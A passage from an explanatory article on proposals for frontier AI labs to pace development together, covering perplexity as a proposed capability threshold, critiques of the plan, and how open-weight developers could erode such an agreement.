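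The proposal followed months of similar statements. In July, 1,324 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, asked the American government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Pachocki later wrote that no company had solved "alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Alignment means getting a model to pursue the goals its developers intend.

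OpenAI suggests using perplexity, among other tests, to decide when a model has reached a limit. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability $p_i$ to the token that actually comes next at position $i$ in a text of $N$ tokens, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right).$$

A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8, and lower is better. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Its one advantage for open models is that anyone with the weights can check the score, though only after release.

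The plan is still vague. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to cover how well people can monitor a model, but doesn't specify where the limit should be or how a developer would pass. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the plan "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That may be too harsh, because OpenAI says it has already paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety, even though this hurt its competitive position.

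OpenAI argues for a shared rule because a developer who slows down alone loses ground. Closed developers who slow down together also lose ground if open ones carry on. In the earlier example with a gap of 4 points, if the leaders stop at an agreed limit, a follower that can only copy gets closer but never passes them. A follower that also gains 1 point a month from its own research takes the lead in the third month. If the leaders only halve their speed, to 1 point a month, this follower's gap slowly shrinks toward zero. An agreement without open developers might therefore provide little more time than the present lag, unless those developers depend almost entirely on copying or run short of chips.

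Open developers would find it difficult to join. Anyone who has a model's weights can train its safeguards away, so a developer could hardly show that the safeguards would still work after release. Amodei mentions research by Anthropic and the company AE Studio that might make open models safer, but presents it only as promising. Until such methods work, an open developer that joined would probably have to keep every model above the limit closed. The lag would no longer be constant either way. If open developers joined, open models would stop at the limit while closed ones continued past it with approved safeguards, and if they refused, open models could catch up or take the lead.

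The closed developers would then be under pressure to abandon the agreement, because they would be losing income and their restraint would no longer keep dangerous capabilities out of reach. They would also have a stronger reason to ask governments for chip controls or limits on open weights, which could slow the followers down. The first sign of strain would probably be a shrinking lag while the closed developers were still keeping to the limit.
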